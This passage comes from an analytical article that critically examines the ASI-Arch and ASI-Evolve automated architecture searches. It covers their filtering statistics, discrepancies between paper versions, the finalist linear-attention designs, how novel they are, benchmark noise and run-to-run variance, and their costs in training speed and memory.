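These cases fit a wider pattern. Across the same 100 designs, the correlation between scores at 20 million and 340 million parameters is −0.06, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The ten designs with the best scores at 20 million parameters average 43.45 at 340 million, the same as all 100 together. Once a design had made it into the table, its benchmark score at the smaller size did not predict its score at the larger one.

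Loss is a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two sizes, but it is much better for identifying weak designs than the best ones. The ten designs with the highest small-scale losses average 3.448 at the larger size, clearly worse than the whole group's 3.427. The ten with the lowest small-scale losses average 3.425, hardly better than the group. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet has the lowest loss at 20 million parameters but ranks 85th at 340 million. Small-scale loss also predicts benchmark scores poorly. Its correlation with the score at 340 million is −0.23 (negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores.

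The table contains only designs that passed both filters, and this kind of selection weakens correlations. Among students at a selective university, for example, entrance exam results may predict grades badly even if they would predict them well among all applicants. The designs that failed at 340 million parameters might have had visibly worse results at 20 million. Without their numbers, nobody outside the project can tell how well the first filter separated successes from failures, although the table does show that it couldn't rank the successes.

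This also affects the choice of parents, because two of the three terms in the fitness score come from the same small networks. ASI-Arch chose parents from the ten designs with the highest fitness, and the differences in benchmark score at that level appear to have been mostly noise. Its choice among good designs was therefore probably closer to random than the ranking suggests. That can still work, as long as the ranking keeps bad designs out of the top ten.

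The improvements also shrink with scale. At 20 million parameters, the 100 designs have an average loss 0.164 below Gated DeltaNet's. At 340 million, the difference is 0.050, less than a third as much. The gap between the two human designs grows instead: Gated DeltaNet leads DeltaNet by 0.007 at the smaller size and by 0.029 at the larger one. Much of what ASI-Arch found may therefore be specific to very small networks, where extra components or parameters make up for a general lack of capacity.

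At 340 million parameters, the average AI design still improves on Gated DeltaNet by more than Gated DeltaNet improves on DeltaNet, both in loss (0.050 against 0.029) and in score (1.35 points against 0.94). This average is somewhat inflated because it covers only designs that passed the test, which includes some that had a lucky run and leaves out equally good ones that had an unlucky run. Liu and colleagues give a single result for each design at each size, so it is impossible to tell how large this effect is.

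### How the finalists were chosen

Liu and colleagues describe the five finalists as top-performing architectures, while Xu and colleagues call them representative architectures that cover diverse design philosophies. The scores fit Xu's description better. ContentSharpRouter became a finalist even though more than half the designs in the table beat its score of 43.42 at 340 million parameters. Its small-scale loss had been the second lowest. Another finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, shares tenth place with 44.02, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, which had the best score, wasn't selected.

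Choosing for variety makes sense if the aim is to learn which kinds of design work. It also makes the finalists' results a little more trustworthy, because the five highest-scoring designs would have been the most likely to have benefited from luck. But the finalists may not be the best designs the search found, and another design might have had a larger lead than the best finalist's 0.97 points.

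### 400 or 150, 106 or 105

The larger of the two discrepancies between the versions is in the number of retrained models. If 106 of about 400 models beat the baselines, roughly one in four designs that did well at 20 million parameters also did well at 340 million. If 105 of about 150 did, the share is 70%. The lower share would mean that the small-scale filter let through many weak designs, and the higher share that it worked rather well. Both figures can be right only if they count different things, such as models that started training and models that completed it.

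If the 10,000 GPU hours of the second stage went into 150 models, each took about 67 GPU hours instead of 25. Either is possible for new code that nobody had optimised, so we can't tell from the total how many models were trained.

The missing 106th design is easier to find. The 2025 table has a row for SpectralContextMixer, with a loss of 5.1512 at 20 million parameters. DeltaNet's loss is far lower, at 4.5749, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 97 rather than 173. A design with SpectralContextMixer's result should have failed the first filter. The table lists its difference from Gated DeltaNet as −0.5834, as if it were an improvement, but its loss was higher by that amount. At 340 million parameters, the same design has a loss of 3.4695 and beats both baselines, though by the smallest margin in the table.

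The 2026 table no longer includes SpectralContextMixer. Its removal very probably explains why the count fell from 106 to 105, though this is inferred from the two tables. The small-scale loss may have been mistyped, or a sign error may have let the design through the filter, but neither would change the overall result.

### One search, three papers

The first paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, appeared in July 2025. Its abstract announced the "first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compared the designs to Move 37, the move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in 2016. The filtering numbers don't support a comparison on that scale, because they show modest improvements over two baselines in short training runs.

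The result appeared again in March 2026 as one of three main demonstrations in *ASI-Evolve*, alongside cleaning training data and designing reinforcement learning algorithms. Xu and colleagues present the architectures as discoveries of the new system, but they come from the same search, with the same 1,773 rounds and the same five finalists. A reader who knew only the two abstracts could mistake this for a successful replication. The correction that lowered the count to 105 came at least half a year before *ASI-Evolve*.

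*ASI-Evolve* also introduces some discrepancies. Its introduction says that the system generated 1,350 candidates in 1,773 rounds, but 1,350 is the number that passed the first filter. It also says that the finalists were trained on 100 billion tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, while the 2026 version of the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion tokens for the same table of results. The larger figure would make the finalists' results considerably stronger evidence, because it means about 77 tokens per parameter instead of 12. The ASI-Arch paper is specifically about this search, which is a reason to prefer its figure, but only the training logs could confirm which figure is correct.

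The October 2026 rewrite of the ASI-Arch paper has a much more sober title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The news reports that followed brought the work to many new readers, but the designs they covered dated from the summer of 2025.

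## What did the system design, and how new is it?

All five finalists keep DeltaNet's memory, add some simpler ways of processing the text in parallel, and use a small extra network to set how much each of these contributes to the layer's output for each token. They differ mainly in how that network calculates the contributions.

### The common plan

A typical layer of this kind has four parallel paths. The delta-rule path writes to and reads from the memory, as in DeltaNet. A short convolution blends the token with the few tokens before it, and a long convolution does the same over a wider span, perhaps a few dozen tokens. The last path copies the token's own vector.

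A convolution learns one weight for each distance (one token back, two tokens back and so on) and uses the same weights everywhere in the text. It therefore takes little compute, and the amount grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But a convolution can't look anything up, so only the memory can retrieve a name from two thousand tokens earlier.

DeltaNet already applies short convolutions to the queries, keys and values before these reach the memory. In the new designs, convolutions also feed the output directly, so when a word depends only on its neighbours, their information can reach the output without going through the memory.

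Liu and colleagues describe the finalists in words. Written as a formula, the shared plan is a weighted sum:

oₜ = w₁dₜ + w₂sₜ + w₃lₜ + w₄cₜ

Here d is the output of the delta-rule path, s and l are the outputs of the short and long convolutions, and c is the copy. The model computes a score z for each path and converts the scores to weights in one of two ways. A softmax router divides a fixed total of 1 among the paths, with wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Independent sigmoid gates compute each weight separately, with wᵢ = σ(zᵢ), so the four weights can add up to anything between 0 and 4.

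Take one token and suppose that the paths' outputs are single numbers (in a real layer they are vectors):

| Path | Output | Score | Softmax weight | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Short convolution | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Long convolution | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Copy | −2 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Weighted sum | | | 3.07 | 4.95 |

Suppose the short convolution's score rises from 1 to 2, as it might if the token also depended on the word just before it. With the softmax router, the short convolution's weight rises to 0.46, but the memory's weight falls from 0.64 to 0.46, even though the memory's score hasn't changed. With sigmoid gates, the short convolution's weight rises to 0.88 and the memory's weight doesn't change. The larger total of the sigmoid weights matters little if the layer rescales its result afterwards, as DeltaNet does.

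Softmax routers also train low-weight paths slowly, because the correction that reaches a path is proportional to its weight. In the table, the copy path gets a twentieth of the correction that the memory gets. A path that starts badly may therefore lose even more weight, until it contributes almost nothing. Liu and colleagues call this gate collapse, and many of the finalists' special features are meant to prevent it.

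### The five finalists

**PathGateFusionNet** routes in two stages. It first divides the weight between the copy path and the other three paths, then divides the latter share among the memory and the two convolutions. Suppose the copy path gets 0.2 and the other three split the remaining 0.8 into 50%, 30% and 20%. Their final weights are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. If the memory's score then rises, only the convolutions lose weight, and the copy path stays at 0.2. With a single softmax over all four paths, the copy path would lose weight too. A small extra connection is always on, so some signal gets through regardless of the routing weights. Each head also has its own output gate.

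**ContentSharpRouter** computes its router's scores from the token and from statistics of the paths' outputs, so the scores partly reflect what each path produced. Each head also learns a temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax and controls how strongly the router favors the highest-scoring paths. With the scores in the table, a temperature of 2 gives the memory a weight of 0.46 and the copy path 0.10, while a temperature of 0.5 gives them 0.86 and 0.002. A head can therefore spread its weight widely early in training and concentrate it later.

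**FusionGatedFIRNet** replaces the softmax router with independent sigmoid gates, so local and long-range paths can both be fully active. (FIR stands for finite impulse response, meaning a filter that looks back a fixed number of steps, as these convolutions do.) It is the only finalist whose description includes a change to the memory. Each head learns a retention factor, which sets how fast old contents fade. Half of an entry is left after about 69 tokens if a head keeps 99% of its memory at each token, or after about 690 if it keeps 99.9%. Gated DeltaNet's decay is more flexible because it changes from token to token, while a learned factor stays fixed after training.

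**HierGateNet** also has two stages, one to divide weight between local and long-range processing and one for the finer split. Its main addition is a minimum weight for each path. A simple way to guarantee a minimum of 0.05 is to give each of four paths that much in advance and let the softmax divide the remaining 0.8. In the example, this would raise the copy path's weight from 0.03 to 0.08. HierGateNet learns a separate minimum for each path and head and adapts it to the context. The memory path needs this protection most, because without the memory a layer can only use tokens within reach of its convolutions.

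**AdaMultiPathGateNet** builds each score from one part shared across the layer, one for the head and one for the token. It uses a tiny floor and an entropy penalty to prevent collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a router spreads its weight. With four paths, it ranges from 0, when one path has all the weight, to 1.39, when all four are equal. The softmax weights in the table have an entropy of 0.95. The penalty increases the training loss when entropy is low, so training shifts weight away from a path entirely only if that improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

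Several of these features add no mixtures that a plain router couldn't produce. A single softmax can produce any set of weights that PathGateFusionNet's two stages can, and scaling all of a router's scores has the same effect as a temperature. Floors and penalties rule out or discourage some mixtures. These features change how easily training finds a good mixture, which may be one reason such designs do well in very short training runs.

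Xu and colleagues conclude in *ASI-Evolve* that adaptive routing is the key to beating DeltaNet. Their results can't establish this, because they compare complete designs, and each finalist has both a router and new paths for it to mix. One test would be to train a layer with the same four paths and fixed mixing weights. If it scored as well as the finalists, the added convolutions would explain the improvement over DeltaNet.

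HierGateNet and ContentSharpRouter have to run every path for every token, because HierGateNet never lets a path's weight reach zero and ContentSharpRouter needs statistics of the paths' outputs before it can weight them. Xu and colleagues also describe the routing as adjusting the computational budget to the input, but the routers adjust only the weight given to each path.

### Gates, convolutions and little else

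The rest of the 105 designs appear to be variations on similar themes. To find out which components the system changed most often, Liu and colleagues had a language model read the motivation for every design and list the components the design was meant to modify. They sorted the resulting 5,000 or so mentions, nearly three per design, into 40 categories by hand. Gates and convolutions were clearly the most common, and mechanisms inspired by physics were rare. The winning designs concentrated more heavily on the common categories than the other designs, which included a wider range of unusual ideas.

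The names in the 2025 table of results give the same impression. Of the 100 designs left after removing SpectralContextMixer, 72 have "gate" or "route" in their names, and another 19 have "fusion" or "fuse". Eighteen names refer to a floor, entropy, temperature or annealing (gradually lowering a temperature), so designs other than the finalists also had safeguards against collapse.

The 105 designs are not independent evidence for gates, because after the first 200 experiments every new design started from the code of one of the ten highest-ranked designs. Once a few gated designs had reached the top ten, their descendants inherited the gates, and the next proposal was likely to be about improving them. A different early success might have led to a different family of designs.

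Liu and colleagues suggest that the preference reflects the literature the language models learned from. That is plausible, since gates and convolutions are common in papers on linear attention. The preference appeared despite a prompt for repeated ideas that recommends physics as a source. The task's limits probably also contributed. Another gate or convolution is easy to add without breaking the rules on speed and on access to later tokens, while an idea from quantum theory first has to be turned into a fast layer that processes text in chunks.

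The counts also depend on what the system wrote about its designs. If a design inherited a long convolution but the system mentioned only the new gate in its motivation, the convolution was not counted. Liu and colleagues have published the code for all the winning designs, built on Flash Linear Attention, an open library of such layers. A count based on that code would be more reliable than one based on the system's explanations.

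### Where did the ideas come from?

The Researcher worked only from past records and the attached notes on papers, so Liu and colleagues assumed that each component came from a paper, the system's own experience, or the language model itself. They used a language model to pick the most likely origin of each component.

| Designs | From papers | From own experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
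| All others | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |

Papers were the largest source in every group, but the winning designs drew more on experience and less on papers and original ideas. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that an AI can't achieve breakthroughs by reusing past successes and has to explore, summarize and discover.

The differences are too small to support that conclusion. The winners have nearly three components each, so they account for only about 300 of the 5,000 components. In a sample of 300, a share near one half typically varies by about three percentage points by chance, so the 3.3-point difference in ideas from papers could easily be luck. The 7.1-point difference in experience is harder to attribute to chance. The gap in originality is between about 20 original components among the winners and the roughly 31 they would have had at the other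 designs' rate. All these estimates assume that the components are independent, but designs in this search inherit from each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A simpler explanation is that the winners may have drawn more on experience because they came later in the search. The 200 cold-start experiments had almost no experience to draw on. If none of their components counted as experience, the remaining 1,573 designs would need to average about 43% to produce the overall figure of 38.2%. That average is only slightly below the winners' 44.8%. Timing would therefore explain most of the gap if few winners came from the first 200 experiments, which is likely if later designs were generally better. A fair comparison would match winners with other designs from the same stage of the search.

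The labels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues call the language model that assigned them an impartial evaluator but do not report that people checked its answers. The model had to choose each idea's most probable source afterward, often from sources with similar content. If one design took a gate from a paper and a later design copied it, the later use could be labeled experience, although the idea came from people. Many of the ideas under "own experiments" may have reached the system this way.

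"Original" is also a generous label. It means that the idea didn't seem to come from the records or notes the Researcher was given. But o3 and GPT-4.1 had very probably learned from papers that weren't among the 100 in the cognition base, and an idea from one of those would look original here. The 6.6% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much of the winning designs was new to the field, if the labels are otherwise right.

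### Was there a Move 37?

The 2025 version compares two designs, StreamAwareRouter and HybridGateFlow, to AlphaGo's Move 37 and presents them as a challenge to researchers' assumptions. Neither was a finalist, and both follow the common plan. StreamAwareRouter takes a weighted sum of the delta rule's output, convolutions of several lengths and a copy path. HybridGateFlow combines the delta rule's output with a short convolution, a long convolution and a copy path, using weights based on statistics. The caption compares HybridGateFlow to a mixture of experts, a widely used human design in which a router distributes work among parallel subnetworks.

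Critics saw the architectures as new combinations of known parts. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper by Liu and colleagues, one commenter objected that the system's developers were making the AlphaGo comparison themselves. The commenter argued that if the result were on that level, someone else would have been impressed enough to make the comparison.

The paper's own analysis supports the critics. Liu and colleagues write that the best designs mostly build on proven techniques instead of pursuing novelty for its own sake, and they compare this with how human scientists work. That description is reasonable, but it makes the designs almost the opposite of Move 37, which became famous because strong human players would not have considered it.

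The parts have clear precedents. *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, discusses H3, Hyena and RWKV, which all combine gates with convolutions, and compares this class of models with long convolutions that have no gates to show what the gates add. One of ASI-Arch's designs, HyenaMAFR, has Hyena in its name.

In *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* (2024), Hazy Research also attributed more than 80% of the difference in quality between gated convolutions and transformers to poor recall of information seen earlier in the text. The finalists sensibly combine convolutions, which handle nearby words, with a delta-rule memory, which does the recall that convolutions are bad at. Others had already tried a similar split, including Yang and colleagues, who combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over a window of recent tokens.

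Improving the parts around the memory wasn't new either. *DeltaNet Explained (Part III)*, a blog post accompanying the 2024 paper on training DeltaNet in parallel, describes how DeltaNet's human designers kept the delta rule and got significantly better results by modernizing the rest of the layer. ASI-Arch started from that improved layer and continued in the same direction.

Designs that recombine known ideas can still be valuable. Gated DeltaNet combined two, with great success. Its designers added a single factor to fix a specific weakness, and they tested that diagnosis directly. But the finalists each add several paths and devices at once, and it isn't clear which of them are necessary.

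People and ASI-Arch also worked on different parts of the problem. Kimi Delta Attention gives the memory a finer-grained decay, and later human work has split DeltaNet's single writing strength b into separate controls for erasing and writing. These changes affect the method's central rule, which determines what a fixed-size memory keeps. According to their descriptions, four of the five finalists do not change that rule, and the fifth adds a simpler decay than Gated DeltaNet's.

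The way the search worked may explain this. A new update rule is useful only if it can run in parallel, and no suitable method for DeltaNet appeared for three years. An ASI-Arch agent that invented a new rule would have had to find such a method while writing the layer, or risk having the monitor stop the run for being too slow. Adding a convolution next to the existing memory was much safer. If this explanation is right, the designs may reflect what this set-up rewarded more than what language models can invent. The models used were also from April 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics and programming.

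### Do the ideas work outside DeltaNet?

A principle that applies to linear attention in general should also improve layers with other memory rules. For the 2026 version of the paper, the developers drew design principles from the successful designs and applied them to three other human-designed architectures. The average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA.

All three gains are positive, which is some evidence that the ideas aren't tied to the delta rule. This is unsurprising, since most of them concern components beside the memory. A convolution and a router can be placed beside Mamba2's memory as easily as DeltaNet's.

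The average gain is 0.85 points, but only about 0.25 without GLA. GLA started with the lowest score of the three, and its large gain only brought it up to about the level of the other two. The rules may have supplied something that GLA lacked and the others already had in some form. If so, a similar gain on an already strong architecture would be unlikely.

The paper also reports one selected variant for each architecture. If the developers tried several and kept the best, part of each gain comes from the selection. Selection would matter little for GLA's 2.05-point gain, but it could account for much of HGRN2's 0.14. A more convincing test would apply one set of rules, fixed in advance, to all three architectures and repeat each training run with different random starting values. It would also need a control that adds the same number of parameters as simply as possible, such as one extra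 convolution with a fixed weight.

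## How much is a gain of 0.97 points worth?

Liu and colleagues measured the 0.97-point gain in the project's largest experiment, where they trained the five finalists and the human-designed baselines at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01 over the 14 tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2. Its lead is 0.97 points over DeltaNet, or about one more correct answer per hundred questions, and 0.63 points over Mamba2.

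The other finalists gained less. The weakest beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points, and the five gains average 0.56, a little over half of the headline 0.97.

One test, WinoGrande, accounts for 0.30 of the 0.97 points. The 14 tests count equally in the average, so FusionGatedFIRNet must have beaten DeltaNet by about 4.2 points on WinoGrande. Its average lead on the other 13 tests is about 0.72 points. The WinoGrande result is odd because the same design had no such advantage at 340 million parameters. At that size it scored 50.99, against 50.83 for DeltaNet and 50 for guessing, and was the weakest of the five finalists on this test. The advantage may appear only in larger networks, or part of the 4.2 points may be luck.

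### Three times Mamba2's gain?

A gain of 0.97 is nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34, but that ratio holds only in one setting. Liu and colleagues also trained the same eight designs at 340 million parameters, again on 15 billion tokens, and tested them on the eight development benchmarks:

| Design | Average, eight tests | BoolQ | Average without BoolQ | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
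| DeltaNet | 46.54 | 52.23 | 45.72 | 27.41 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.32 | 60.12 | 45.50 | 27.62 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 | 59.24 | 46.21 | 27.08 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 48.51 | 60.58 | 46.79 | 26.76 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 48.34 | 60.28 | 46.64 | 26.80 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 48.29 | 59.24 | 46.73 | 26.37 |
| HierGateNet | 48.24 | 58.38 | 46.79 | 26.56 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 48.18 | 60.52 | 46.42 | 26.62 |

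At this size, PathGateFusionNet is the best design. It gains 1.97 points over DeltaNet, about 1.5 times Mamba2's gain of 1.30. FusionGatedFIRNet comes third.

DeltaNet scores 52.23 on BoolQ, while the other seven networks score between 58 and 61. None of the eight beats a program that always answers "yes", so DeltaNet may just answer "no" more often than the others. Yet BoolQ accounts for more than half of the finalists' mean gain of 1.77 points. Their mean gain on the other benchmarks is 0.95.

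Without BoolQ, Gated DeltaNet scores slightly below DeltaNet. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text is also worse. But Yang and colleagues had found a clear improvement over DeltaNet. The discrepancy may be chance, or the training recipe may suit some designs better than others.

The ratio between the AI designs' gain and Mamba2's therefore depends on the size of the networks, the tests, and whether one takes the best finalist or the average:

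| Setting | AI gain over DeltaNet | Mamba2's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 14 tests, best finalist | 0.97 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 1.3 billion, 14 tests, mean of five | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion, 14 tests, weakest finalist | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 340 million, eight tests, best finalist | 1.97 | 1.30 | 1.5 |
| 340 million, eight tests, mean of five | 1.77 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 340 million, without BoolQ, best finalist | 1.07 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
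| 340 million, without BoolQ, mean of five | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.9 |

The AI designs score higher than Mamba2 in every row but one, which is a better argument for them than any ratio. When a ratio's denominator is small, a slight change in scores can change the ratio a lot. If Mamba2 had scored a quarter of a point higher at 1.3 billion parameters, the headline ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 2.9.

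The AI designs' advantage also shrinks as the networks grow. On the same eight tests, the finalists' mean gain fell from 1.77 points at 340 million parameters to 0.77 at 1.3 billion. DeltaNet's odd BoolQ score at the smaller size may explain part of the drop. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate from, but the decline matters because companies often deploy models with far more than 1.3 billion parameters.

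### How many questions the gain depends on

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. With another sample, every score would be a little different. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a network that answers a share p of N questions correctly, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

It is largest when p is one half. The table gives this maximum for each of the 14 tests, using the number of questions in the standard versions:

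| Test | What it asks | Questions | Largest standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 5,153 | 0.70 |
| PIQA | everyday physics | 1,838 | 1.17 |
| HellaSwag | most plausible continuation | 10,042 | 0.50 |
| WinoGrande | which noun a sentence refers to | 1,267 | 1.40 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 2,376 | 1.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 1,172 | 1.46 |
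| Social IQA | social situations | 1,954 | 1.13 |
| BoolQ | yes or no, about a passage | 3,270 | 0.87 |
| RACE | English reading exams | 1,045 | 1.55 |
| SWAG | what happens next | 20,006 | 0.35 |
| SciQ | science | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| QA4MRE | questions about a document | 120 | 4.56 |
| BBQ | social bias | 58,492 | 0.21 |
| MetaBench | a condensed mix of other tests | 858 | 1.71 |

The first eight are the development benchmarks and the last six are the generalization benchmarks. Squaring the 14 errors, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by 14 gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the 14-test average.

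QA4MRE accounts for more than half of the sum of squares. It has only 120 questions but counts as much in the 14-test average as BBQ, which has 58,492. One more correct answer on QA4MRE raises the average by 0.06 points, almost the weakest finalist's whole lead. Six more correct answers would raise it by more than Mamba2's 0.34.

The relevant error is the standard error of the difference between two networks' scores. Both networks answered the same questions, so a sample with unusually easy questions raises both scores, and the error depends on how often exactly one of the two gets a question right. If they had answered different questions, it would be √2 times the standard error of one network, or 0.62 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models on the same questions and found a rule of thumb that, on many tests, the standard error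 of the difference is about the same as that of one model alone.

That gives an error of 0.44 points here. This may be somewhat too high, because the rule gives the error for two networks that each get half the questions right and disagree on a quarter of them, and networks trained on the same text may disagree less. If they disagreed on 15% of the questions, the error would be 0.34 points. Calculating the exact value would require each network's answers to the individual questions.

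By the same rule, FusionGatedFIRNet's 4.2-point lead on WinoGrande is about three standard errors. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if this were the only comparison, but five finalists on 14 tests make 70 comparisons. With that many, luck alone would produce at least one lead this large in roughly one study out of ten.

### How much identical training runs differ

Besides question sampling, the training seed is a source of error. The seed is a number that determines a network's initial random parameters and the random order of the training texts, so two runs of the same design with different seeds produce different networks with different scores. Liu and colleagues report a single run per design at 1.3 billion parameters, so an estimate of this variation has to come from other studies.

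The most pessimistic estimate comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2025), in which Allen-Zhu trained models of the same size on 100 billion tokens. Changing the random seed moved accuracy on a benchmark by 2 to 4 points, while architectures differed by only 1 to 2. The differences between seeds remained large when he fixed the order of the texts and varied only the starting parameters. HellaSwag scores and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable across seeds.

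An average over many tests varies much less, because high scores on some tests partly cancel low scores on others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 copies of a model with one billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. They found that the variation between copies closely tracks the variation between the last few saved versions of a single run, which takes much less compute to measure. For a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the variation between saved versions was 2.4% of the score on BoolQ and 0.5% on HellaSwag. On an average of nine tests, it was 0.6%, or 0.3 points at a score of 51.

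Other studies report similar or smaller variation between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, a standard deviation of 0.25. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found a variation of only 0.1 points for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, but its three runs shared the first 90% of their training. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can be less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions.

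ASI-Arch's results allow a rough check on run-to-run variation. The system sometimes gave several similar designs the same name, and the 2026 table lists their results at 340 million parameters on separate rows. The two designs called FusionGateX ended training with almost the same loss, 3.4298 and 3.4291, but their average scores were 43.37 and 42.48. Four names appear more than once, and the standard deviation of scores among designs with the same name is about 0.3 points. Some of this variation comes from real differences between the designs, so run-to-run variation alone may be smaller.

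If random training varies each network's score by 0.3 points, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.4. This overlaps with the question-sampling error of 0.44, because random training causes some of the disagreement between two networks on individual questions. Half a point is therefore a reasonable estimate of the total error in a difference between two designs, which would be 0.6 if the two errors were independent.

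By that standard, FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet is about two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. Its 0.63-point lead over Mamba2 is a little more than one standard error, and Mamba2's 0.34-point lead over DeltaNet is less than one. The experiment can't establish that Mamba2 beats DeltaNet, so Mamba2's gain is a poor unit for measuring other gains.

Averaging the five finalists' gains only partly reduces the error, because all five are measured against the same DeltaNet run. If that run scored low by chance, all five gains are too large. The mean gain is 0.56 points, and its error is still about 0.4 points.

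### The best of five

FusionGatedFIRNet's gain of 0.97 points is also the largest of five results, and the largest of several noisy results tends to overestimate the true gain. For example, a golfer's best round of the year overstates how well they usually play.

Suppose all five finalists were equally good, with a true gain of 0.56 points, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.35 (half a point divided by √2, because only one of the two networks in each comparison changes). On average, the highest of five random draws is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain would then be 0.56 + 1.16 × 0.35 = 0.97 points for the highest-scoring finalist and 0.15 for the lowest. The published gains are 0.97 and 0.07.

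The exact match is a coincidence, since 0.35 is only an estimate, but luck alone could easily produce the whole spread among the finalists. There is no good evidence that FusionGatedFIRNet is better than the other four, and its real gain is probably closer to 0.56 than to 0.97. The change of winner between the two sizes is also consistent with luck.

The effect grows with the number of designs to choose from. Among 105 equally good designs, the luckiest would score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter had the best score in the short training runs at 340 million parameters, 1.1 points above the average AI design. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, luck could account for about two thirds of that lead.

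For the final comparison, every finalist started again from random parameters, so a lucky training run earlier in the search couldn't help it at 1.3 billion parameters. But ASI-Arch had already used the eight development tests to choose designs, so a design that happened to suit those tests would have kept that advantage.

### Is the improvement just chance?

When the paper appeared, some readers online suspected that the system had produced many designs of similar quality and that the winners had good numbers through random variation. Random variation quite possibly explains the ranking of the finalists, but the loss figures don't fit it as an explanation of the whole improvement.

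Loss varies much less between runs than benchmark scores do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.008 in their loss, so two runs would typically differ by about 0.012. After a billion tokens at 340 million parameters, FusionGatedFIRNet's loss was 0.101 below DeltaNet's and 0.072 below Gated DeltaNet's, which is about eight and six times the typical difference. The training setups differed, but even if runs varied twice as much in the ASI-Arch experiments, luck would be very unlikely to explain these gaps.

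The advantage persists with longer training. After 15 billion tokens, all five finalists have lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than any of the three human designs. The same is true on LAMBADA, where the finalists range from 33.4 to 38.3 and the human designs from 38.7 to 42.1. If all eight designs were equally good, the five finalists would have a 1 in 56 chance of taking the top five places on a given measure.

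The finalists are therefore almost certainly better than DeltaNet at predicting text under these training conditions. It is less clear how much this helps with anything else. Allen-Zhu warns that perplexity is an unreliable guide to ability. Some architectures reach a low perplexity early in training because they memorize quickly, but still do badly at complex reasoning.

Liu and colleagues answer doubts about the benchmark gains with the six generalization tests, which were not used in the search. If the designs had only adapted to the development tests, they should have no advantage on the new ones. The finalists' mean gain is 0.77 points on the eight development tests and 0.56 on all 14, so their mean gain on the six new tests is about 0.28 points ((14 × 0.56 − 8 × 0.77) / 6 ≈ 0.28).

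That gain is positive, but only a little more than a third of the gain on the familiar tests. The six new tests also can't show whether most of the improvement was specific to the development tests, because QA4MRE makes up a sixth of their average. The standard error of that average is about 0.9 points, so a gain of 0.28 is compatible with either no improvement or the full 0.77. Counting each question equally would solve the problem with QA4MRE, but BBQ would then largely determine the result. Leaving QA4MRE out would be simpler.

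Repeated training runs would provide much better evidence. If retraining used 25 GPU hours per billion tokens, training a 340-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens would take about 375 GPU hours. Four extra runs each for DeltaNet and one finalist would have taken about 3,000 GPU hours, or 15% of what the search used. With five runs per design, the run-to-run error in the difference between their scores would fall from about 0.4 points to about 0.2. Heineman and colleagues also recommend averaging the scores of the last few saved versions of each network, which takes less compute.

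### The cost in speed and memory

According to measurements in the 2026 version, the finalists train 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and use 42 to 99% more memory. They process prompts at about half DeltaNet's speed.

Some extra computing time is unavoidable because the finalists perform more computation per token. Optimized code for the new components might reduce the difference, but nobody knows by how much.

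Training on an equal number of tokens gives the AI designs more computing time than DeltaNet. If a finalist processes 18% fewer tokens per second, DeltaNet can process 18.3 billion tokens in the time the finalist needs for 15 billion. If the finalist processes 32% fewer, DeltaNet can process 22.1 billion.

The results at 340 million parameters allow an estimate of how much DeltaNet would gain from the extra text. On the seven development tests other than LAMBADA, DeltaNet averaged 41.16 after one billion tokens and 48.84 after 15 billion. That is a gain of 7.7 points over slightly less than four doublings of the text, or about 2 points per doubling. At this rate, the extra text would add 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is at least the finalists' average gain.

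This estimate is probably too high, because each further doubling usually adds less, and the larger network may respond differently. But even half the estimate would cancel at least half of the finalists' mean gain of 0.56 points.

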